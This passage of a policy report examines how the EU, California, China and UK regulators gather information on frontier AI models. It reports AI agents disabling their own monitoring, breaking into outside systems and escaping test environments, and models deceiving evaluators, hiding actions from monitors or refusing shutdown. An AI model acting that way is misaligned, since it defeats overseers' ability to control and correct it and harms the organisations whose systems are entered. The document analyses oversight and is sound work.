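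A panel member might read a new paper showing that training on a few hundred examples removes the safeguards from one company's model. The panel could then ask the Commission to find out whether other developers had tested for the same weakness and what they found. The panel cannot compel developers to answer, because the Commission decides whether to act on the request. But the Commission would find it hard to justify having ignored a written request from experts if the danger later proved real. The Commission can also appoint panel members as evaluators without a separate selection process, which could save time when a model is already in use.

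The whistleblower tool lets people inside the companies contact officials, which partly makes up for the officials' lack of power to interview them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), people who work with AI providers can use it to report possible violations securely, and the Office treats what they send as confidential. Even a tip that proves nothing can help the Commission decide what to request. In the Lyon example, an engineer might reveal that the developer had run a second series of tests and left it out of the model report. The Commission could then demand that series specifically, and the developer would risk a fine if it denied that the tests existed.

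Whistleblower law often doesn't protect employees who report conduct that is dangerous but legal. This gap is narrower in the EU, because an employee who thinks the company has ignored a serious danger can argue that it has broken its legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The uncertainty about testing weakens this argument for a model that the company uses only internally.

Businesses that build products on a developer's model can complain through a separate channel. They may be the first to notice that an update has weakened a safeguard, since they see how the model behaves with their own customers. According to Mondaq's briefing, a well-supported complaint can give the Office a factual basis for opening an inquiry.

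### What would have been different in May

In May 2026, before these powers applied, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, but meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview had produced no access. The Decoder reported that Regnier avoided a question about whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos. The Commission had not yet decided who would use the OpenAI model, but was considering the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and DG Connect, its department for digital policy.

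*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Anthropic later offered ENISA access to Mythos. Virkkunen pointed out that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. The approaching deadline may have encouraged Anthropic to make the offer, but the company still chose what to offer and to whom.

With its present powers, the Commission could have ordered Anthropic to give the Commission's own evaluators access to the weights of Mythos Preview, or to a version with its safeguards off, and set a deadline. Anthropic might still have argued that the model was not on the EU market, because it had released it only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. The Commission could have replied that even a limited release counts if the recipients include European businesses, but a court might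 have needed far longer to decide than the few months for which the information was most valuable.

Washington might also have asked Anthropic to hold the model back, as it later did with Britain. Unlike Britain, the Commission could threaten a fine, which would make refusal expensive but leave the company facing conflicting demands from Washington and the Commission. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could worsen relations with Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

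The Office also needs staff who can test well the models it has a legal right to access. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy organisation Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for enforcement. The Office has since expanded and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. But if an inexperienced team fails to make a model complete a cyberattack, a developer will still cite the failure as evidence of safety.

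In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, Pour Demain and other organisations object that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to follow the August requests with evaluations, fines and withdrawals from the market where necessary. Building that capacity seems more urgent, because fines for misleading answers can deter developers only if somebody can tell which answers are misleading.

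The need for secure facilities may be a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Officials would need very strong protection to keep a copy of a frontier model's weights in Brussels, but the implementing regulation also lets them work on the developer's own servers, without moving the weights. They would then have to rely on the company's equipment and on its assurance that nobody was watching. For many questions they would not need the weights at all. They could learn a good deal by querying a model with its safeguards turned off, and gain experience before asking for anything more sensitive.

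In December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" in the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not yet used its power to order access to either company's models.

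## California's confidential risk summaries and incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, deals more directly than the EU's AI Act with models that stay inside a company. It is disputed how far the EU law covers a model that a developer is still testing. SB 53 requires the largest developers to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about catastrophic risks from internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company.

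### What goes to the public and what goes to the state

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

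| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The public | By the time of release |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Cal OES, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
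| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

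The published framework must explain, among other things, how a company tests for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use. The company must follow the framework. But according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill set no particular standards for what companies disclose and required them only to explain whether and how they manage these risks. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details if they keep the full text for five years.

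The California Legislature exempted the private reports from the state's public records law, finding that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Companies send the reports through a secure portal, which the public can also use to report incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

### The months before release

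SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. Hundreds of employees could therefore use a model every day without the developer publishing anything about it. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute raised the same problem in their letter to the prime minister.

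Internal use has its own dangers, because a model that writes code for its developer may be able to reach the company's source code, its unreleased weights and the systems that monitor the model. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites an example, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI made this public, though SB 53 probably would not have required it to.

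The law can give the state information about a model several months before the public report is due. Suppose a developer's engineers begin using a new model on 1 February and the company releases it on 1 August, when the public report is due. A quarterly summary could reach Cal OES at the end of March, four months earlier. If the company chose a six-month schedule instead, the summary might not arrive until the end of June. The schedule has to be reasonable, but the law does not specify who decides whether it is.

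Companies must summarize "any assessment" of the risk, so a company that has made none has nothing to send. The framework partly closes this loophole, because a company that promises in its framework to do an assessment before extensive internal use breaks the law if it skips it.

### What a useful summary would contain

SB 53 does not specify what the summaries must cover, so two companies could comply by submitting very different documents.

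| What officials need to know | A vague summary | A useful summary |
|---|---|---|
| How the company uses the model | Staff use frontier models for research | Since February, 900 engineers have used an unreleased model to write code, and agents run it overnight |
| What the model can reach | Access follows company policy | It can edit training code but cannot copy weights |
| What the tests found | No unacceptable risk | It hid a forbidden action from the monitor in 11 of 200 attempts; the previous model did so in 2 of 200 |
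| How well the safeguards work | The company has several layers of protection | Staff check 5% of agents' actions; monitoring failed for nine hours in March |
| What would change the decision | The company keeps risks under review | It will stop overnight use if the model evades the monitor in more than 10% of attempts |

Everything in the vague version could be true. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would be difficult to prove that "several layers of protection" misled anyone. With the useful version, officials could ask what the agents were doing during the nine hours without monitoring, and check in the next summary whether the rate of hidden actions had risen from 5.5% towards the company's own limit of 10%.

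Even the useful version of the summary omits the transcripts, so officials cannot tell whether the 200 attempts resembled the model's real work. The law also requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers submit, but does not require it to review the summaries.

### Which incidents count

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
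- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

These definitions omit some incidents that a government would badly want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would probably not have to tell Cal OES until somebody got hurt. The deception category is the most useful for early warning because it does not require an injury. It might cover agents that disabled their own monitoring, but only if the developer concluded that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer would have an obvious reason not to conclude that.

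CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the reporting threshold as a high bar. In September, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

The deadline also depends on when a company discovers an incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the law does not define "discover". Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI firms often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. If an agent escaped on 1 March and its developer noticed on 1 June, the report would be due on 16 June, 107 days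 after the escape. A 48-hour deadline, which state officials recommended in November, would cut this to 94 days. The shorter deadline is worth having for incidents that companies notice at once, but better monitoring would help far more with those they notice late.

There appears to be no public count of the incident reports or risk summaries that Cal OES has received. Its first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page that tracks reports owed to legislators. The report will give the Legislature and the governor anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, the report may have to be vague to keep them anonymous. Even a bare total would be informative, though. A total of zero would mean that companies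 either decided that none of the year's escapes met the definition or failed to report some that did.

The annual report does not have to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many companies sent one unless Cal OES chooses to disclose it.

### Checking what the companies send

The most detailed guidance on putting SB 53 into practice is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, published on 10 November 2026. It starts from much the same dilemma as Wills, between regulating too early and too late, and explains that SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The law relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to manage risks and disclose their reasons, and on government bodies to verify their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*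 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) first outlined this approach for the state.

Singer and colleagues observe that several risks became real in the year after the law passed. Models found previously unknown software flaws and got into external databases without authorization. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also think early decisions, including how much detail frameworks should contain and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency, will shape the law's effects for years.

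SB 53 defines the companies' part in this exchange much more fully than the government's. It gives Cal OES no express power to demand the tests behind a summary, question the staff who ran them or test the model directly. It also does not require outside audits, which the vetoed SB 1047 would have required. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said in February that it was too soon to judge the new law and predicted that audits could return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

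Cal OES could still check a fair amount using the documents it has. When a company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. If that summary described a worrying cyber test from March, officials could look for the same test in the confidential summary covering March. If the test were missing, there might be a good reason, but officials could ask the company about it. They could also compare companies with one another, as bank examiners do. This would be easier if Cal OES published a template, because companies now choose their own format and can choose their own schedule.

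Employees could also inform the government about risks. SB 53 protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. This fills much of the usual gap in whistleblower protection, but only for employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who noticed the danger first would have to rely on older law, which still has that gap. Covered employees would report to a federal authority or to the attorney general, who may pass the report to other state agencies. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the penalty is only $10,000 per violation of these protections.

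The attorney general has more power than Cal OES to press a company for answers, but may still not get them. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026 and sued the company in November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes his complaint that OpenAI had supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has tested the allegations.

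Fines under SB 53 are unlikely to make much difference. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company large enough to be fined. The penalty section covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under that section if they don't.

State officials seem to agree that the law needs more verification. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that in November the Government Operations Agency recommended that licensed outside organisations test models continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state might also assign the auditors itself, so that companies could not choose their own. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation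 METR had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

Another recommendation would require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This would make the internal-use summaries considerably more useful, because it is harder to be vague about a number than about risk management. If the share of a company's computing power that went to automated research rose from 5% to 30% in two quarters, officials would know that something important had changed, and they could check the figure against records of what its computers were running.

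None of this is law yet. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the Legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through on the recommendations.

### Whether an emergency agency can read the reports

According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law suddenly made Cal OES "an important governing body for frontier AI". The choice is understandable, because the agency would have to help coordinate the response if an AI system damaged the power grid, so it has good reason to want an early warning. California's *Government Code section 11549.65* also already requires it to analyse, as appropriate, how generative AI could threaten the state's critical infrastructure, including through events with mass casualties.

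California's cybersecurity centre handles the SB 53 reports. Newsom has expanded the centre's role as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2026). Its analysts should understand a report that a model had stolen credentials and entered a hospital's network. They would probably have more trouble interpreting the test result for the invented model that hid its actions in 11 of 200 attempts. They would need to know how hard the test was, whether the model detected that it was being tested and how the monitor worked. A summary about biological weapons would require yet another kind of expert.

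Cal OES has begun to find some of these people. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there. But another co-writer has joined Anthropic and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies that report to it for the same small group of experts.

Cal OES and the attorney general can get outside help with incident reports, because the law lets them share the reports with the federal government and appropriate state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The federal testing center in the Commerce Department could compare an incident with its own test results, and California's public health officials could advise on a biological threat. The summaries of risks from internal use are harder to share, because the sharing provision does not mention them and Cal OES must restrict access to people with a specific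 need to know. An outside expert might qualify, but a cautious official could easily decide otherwise. Explicitly allowing Cal OES to consult cleared experts would be a simple improvement.

California could also lose some of the information it now receives. Cal OES may designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own, provided the federal rule is at least roughly as strict, even if it doesn't require any reports to be sent to California. If the federal government introduced mandatory incident reporting and Cal OES accepted it as equivalent, companies would no longer have to file a separate report with the state, but the state would depend on federal officials to pass on what they learned.

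### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have followed California's example by combining published safety frameworks with incident reports to the government. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus in favour of such frameworks, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. It also announced a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Like Cal OES, the department will need to hire AI specialists, but it has long experience of reviewing confidential company documents and questioning companies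 about them.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company had run the tests it described, which neither a framework nor an incident report can show. The state will learn more if it gets the auditor's full findings than if it gets only a conclusion that the company complied. An annual audit may also come too late for a model that the company has been using internally for most of the year.

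Three states collect incident reports, and if they shared these reports, officials could compare what a company told each state about the same event. SB 53 does not clearly allow California to share its reports with other states. It lets Cal OES share them with "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own.

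## China's filing system for generative AI

China has required some technology companies to file information about their algorithms since March 2022, well before the EU or any American state had comparable rules for AI developers. Chinese officials can also block a chatbot's release until they have tested it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the system and is mainly concerned with the content that chatbots produce.

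The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, the requirement covers nearly every chatbot and image generator open to the public, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses.

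### From application to approval

The CAC has said little about how it tests models. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructed the procedure in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Bit Wise warns that the lawyers sometimes contradicted one another and that the procedure kept changing.

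Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to launch a chatbot. It first registers its algorithm in a database that the CAC created for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a news or video feed. The lawyers described this step as largely a formality. A public chatbot then needs a second and much harder filing, for which the company submits:

- a report on its own security assessment
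- the agreement it makes with users
- its rules for the people who label training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The company also creates accounts so that officials can try the model. If they dislike its answers, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. The Shanghai office of the CAC forwards the application to the central office for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. Some of the lawyers thought provincial offices ran their own tests, while others thought these offices only passed on the documents.

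Scholars have disagreed about whether this is a registration system or a licensing system. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, replied in effect that officials had turned registration into licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view. A company never formally fails, because it can always revise the model and try again, but it cannot launch the service until it succeeds. The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies gave up.

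By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November. Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration for products that only call on a model someone else has already filed. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gave a total of 748 filed services at the end of 2025. The CAC therefore approved about 50 a month in 2026, up from about 37 a month the year before.

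### A thousand answers

*Cybersecurity Technology* is the national standard that supports these filings (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", from subversion to pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover harm to individuals, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

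A company should have at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly, and at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, updated monthly.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training data | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Software checks the training data | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| People check the model's answers | 1,000 answers | 90% acceptable |
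| Software checks the model's answers | 1,000 answers | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse all political questions. The questions the model should answer come from a bank that covers China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects.

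To test the model's answers, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from its bank, and people read the responses. At least 900 responses must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's raw responses, before keyword filters or other software remove anything, so users should see fewer bad responses than the testers do.

If 900 answers in a sample of 1,000 pass, the true pass rate for that bank of questions probably lies between about 88% and 92%. That is precise enough for an official to easily distinguish this model from one that passes 80% of the time, and to see whether an update had made it much worse.

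But a model can pass overall while failing completely on one subject. Suppose the 2,000 questions include 50 on the promotion of terrorism, the minimum for that risk. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. If the model gave unacceptable answers to all 25 and answered everything else well, it would score 97.5% and pass. It could fail completely on three risks of this size and still score about 92.5%. An official who asked for separate results on each risk would see the problem.

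Rare failures are harder to find. If a model gives a harmful answer to one question in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 questions will miss the problem about 90% of the time. A service that answered 10 million questions a day would give about 1,000 harmful answers in that time.

The company also writes the test questions. The standard suggests that it use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, but doesn't require different questions for the final test. A high score could then be weak evidence, because the model may have been improved on the same questions. Officials can correct for this in their own tests if they use questions the company has never seen. US agencies can avoid the problem by keeping their exercises secret.

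It is also uncertain how strictly companies follow the standard. The sample sizes come from a reference appendix, although the 90% pass mark for answers is among the main requirements. Translators of the standard at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology question whether officials can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

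### What officials learned from the registry

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) argues that China's early AI rules increased the state's capacity to regulate as well as its control. The registry for recommendation algorithms gave officials a standard form that they could reuse in each new regulation. Officials also had to talk to the companies. At the first meetings about the filings, officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies had to explain their algorithms with metaphors. Sheehan considers such meetings awkward but probably necessary, because officials find out what they don't know and can then learn it or hire people who already know it. He writes that the information in the forms themselves may or may not prove useful.

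He was right that later rules would build on the registry. The 2022 rules on synthetic media and the 2023 rules on generative AI both reused it, and Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* later described it as a cornerstone of the whole regime. The filing system built on the registry has also expanded to new kinds of product. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest batch of 133 services includes three that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction.

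It is harder to show that officials learned much from what companies filed. The current standard grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, published about six months after the Interim Measures took effect. The final version of the current standard is much more detailed than a draft from May 2024, for example on keeping personal information and copyrighted work out of training data. Officials might well have asked for such detail after reviewing applications in the meantime. But Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so the expertise may have come directly from the companies. Involving companies in drafting is a quick way for a government to learn, but it also lets them influence the tests they will have to pass.

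The CAC's decision to add a second filing for generative AI fits either view. Officials may have realized from the first registry that they couldn't learn enough from paperwork, and started testing models themselves as a result. Or they may have learned so little about language models from the first registry that they had to start again.

Workload probably limits how much officials learn now. In 2024 one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the thorough process for high-risk models. Only 190 models had completed it by that August. The 133 services approved in September and October 2026 average more than three per working day, which leaves little time to investigate odd results. Some lawyers also said the CAC had outsourced the testing. If so, much of the practical knowledge may stay with its contractors.

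The Ministry of Commerce provides a better example of officials collecting information to write a rule. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to the list of those whose export China prohibits or restricts. While the public comments on the draft, companies must already register any export of these technologies in advance. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets this as a way to gather data before deciding what should need a licence. Sheehan's argument implies that officials would use a register this way, but the ministry's register concerns who gets Chinese technology, and officials will learn little from it about whether a model is safe.

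### Severe risks and the release gate

The CAC can hold back a public service, which partly supports the claim in the title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026). If a Chinese company built a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, officials would have a chance to stop its launch. But they would first have to notice the danger, and the standard would be little help because its list of 31 risks does not mention hacking, weapons or loss of control. A broad category such as endangering national security might cover a request for help with a cyberattack, but the test would record only whether the answer was acceptable.

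The accounts that companies give officials appear to allow only ordinary queries, so a refusal would not show whether the model could carry out a cyberattack. Ten attempts on the British cyber range revealed far more about this danger than 1,000 answers would, because the model had to carry out the attack.

CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. A set of questions would probably miss this behaviour.

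The filings also cover only part of what Chinese developers do. Zou's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* describes the Interim Measures as aimed at services for the public, particularly the safety of their content. The standard also defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public. A company that kept its most capable model for its own researchers would apparently have nothing to file for it. California's confidential summaries are meant to fill that gap. Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so the version somebody uses may differ from the one officials tested.

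Chinese officials do consider severe risks, even though the CAC's tests are narrow. CNA reports that a safety framework produced under the CAC's guidance in 2024 said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 edition added that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* announced a third edition on 14 September 2026. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean article, this edition treats AI agents and robots as separate sources of risk and discusses models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down. It calls for companies to give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, and for a person to approve its high-risk actions. It also sorts risks into five levels, which might help the CAC decide which models should go through the thorough process.

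These frameworks are guidance, and companies don't have to follow them in detail until officials turn them into standards. Officials have started to do this for agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy that identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. In September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

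China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, the head of the AI safety group Concordia AI, told CNA that it would be the world's first such standard. If companies had to test whether their agents try to escape and report the results in their filings, the CAC could use its existing power over launches to act on a severe risk. Its officials would need skills beyond those required to check a chatbot's answers. If the standard applied only to public services, it would still not cover models that companies use only internally.

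A general AI law could cover both kinds of model. In 2023, after the State Council said it would start preparing a draft, Sheehan expected such a law in the coming years. In August 2026, a senior foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*.

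## Data protection and consumer regulators using existing powers

A government can question AI developers without waiting for an AI law. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), oversees organisations that handle personal data, including companies that train AI models on text from the web. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers and competition, and can order companies to answer questions. Both agencies had staff and legal powers long before chatbots like ChatGPT came out.

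### What the ICO asked ten developers

The ICO opened a public consultation on generative AI in January 2024 and received more than 200 responses. That December, in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024), it reported a "serious lack of transparency" in the industry, especially about training data. But a consultation collects only what people choose to send. In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise developers directly.

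The ICO picked 11 companies based on how likely they were to break the rules, their share of the UK market and how risky their training data was. Ten have since changed how they handle personal data or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot. That investigation also covers the company that runs the social network X in Europe.

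According to *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), a summary of the results by the law firm TLT, the developers gave the ICO information about their practices. The ICO used this and its own view of where the law was unclear to choose five subjects to concentrate on. It describes the process as supervision and engagement, which suggests that it mostly asked without issuing formal demands, though the companies knew it could issue them. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the maximum fine for ignoring an information notice, the ICO's formal demand for answers, is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Security Institute cannot threaten a fine when it asks the same companies for a model.

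### Vague purposes and thin evidence

Several of the weaknesses concern "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets a company use personal data without people's consent. To rely on it, a company has to identify a legitimate purpose, show that using the data is necessary for it, and show that people's interests don't outweigh that purpose. The ICO found problems with all three steps. Developers had not identified a specific purpose for each type of data at each stage of training, had little evidence that using the data was necessary, and had not assessed in detail how well their safeguards protected people.

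If a developer trained a model on ten years of posts from a public forum about illness, "improving AI products" would probably be too broad a purpose. The developer would also have to explain why it could not have used licensed text or synthetic (artificially generated) data instead. If it relied on a filter to remove people's names, it would need to show that the filter worked, perhaps by checking 10,000 filtered posts and reporting that 40 still contained a name.

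In the summary of its 2024 consultation, the ICO had already pointed out that developers could get data without scraping the web, for instance by licensing it from publishers that collect it directly from people. Nearly two years later, the ICO still found that companies had not explained whether an alternative would have worked.

National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports the most worrying finding, that many developers did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal data. The consultation had shown that companies were telling the public too little. Supervision showed that some of them did not know whether their training data included personal data, and a rule that only requires companies to publish what they know would not fix that.

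The ICO handles this kind of ignorance well. Unless developers can demonstrate that their datasets contain no special category data (especially sensitive information, such as a person's health, religion or political opinions), the ICO considers that they are probably processing it, whether they mean to or not. A company therefore gains nothing by not checking its datasets. California's SB 53 has no such presumption about the risks of internal use.

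Privacy notices were also poor. Some used phrases such as "training data may incidentally include personal data", from which readers learn almost nothing. Others spread the information over several documents, or left it unclear whether they applied to the developer's customers or to other people whose data it had taken from the web. The ICO also objected to developers that had a blanket policy of refusing people's requests about their data. In response, developers published separate notices about model training or rewrote existing ones. They also committed to updating their legitimate interests assessments and providing evidence that their training approaches worked.

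### From private answers to public guidance

The ICO published its conclusions on 8 October 2026 in *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*. The report uses what the ICO learned from a few companies to set expectations for everyone who trains a model on personal data. A small firm that adapts somebody else's model can now find out, without being investigated, that a vague purpose is unlikely to be enough.

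In the ICO's view, a model can itself contain personal data, depending on whether someone could use it to pick out an individual, link records about the same person or extract the training data, according to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*. The ICO also warned that extracted data might include passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to other systems, which an attacker could use to break in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*.

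The ICO also acknowledged that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and it is raising this with the government. This is a small example of what Wills hopes supervision will achieve, although the ICO already had rules to enforce.

The public still can't tell how much has changed. The phrase "made, or committed to make" covers both finished work and promises, and the accounts of the findings attribute the weaknesses to developers in general, so customers can't find out which company had the weakest evidence. The ICO says it is monitoring progress. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* is more sceptical, and suggests that the central question might be what happens when a very large company ignores the law. The investigation of X and xAI may provide an answer, though the ICO has said it won't comment until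 the investigation is over.

### Questions about agents

The ICO has also contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of AI agents, some of which reportedly got round protections and entered outside systems. It wanted to establish what risk assessments and safeguards were in place at the time. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". A safety regulator would ask nearly the same questions, and the ICO can ask them because an agent that breaks into a company's systems may find personal data there.

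It makes sense to include the institute because it runs its own tests, and government testers can make mistakes too. In October, the ICO said these inquiries were ongoing. It also asked developers, businesses and experts to explain by 20 November how they were managing the data protection risks of agents. It plans to use the replies in guidance and in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

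### The FTC's power to study an industry

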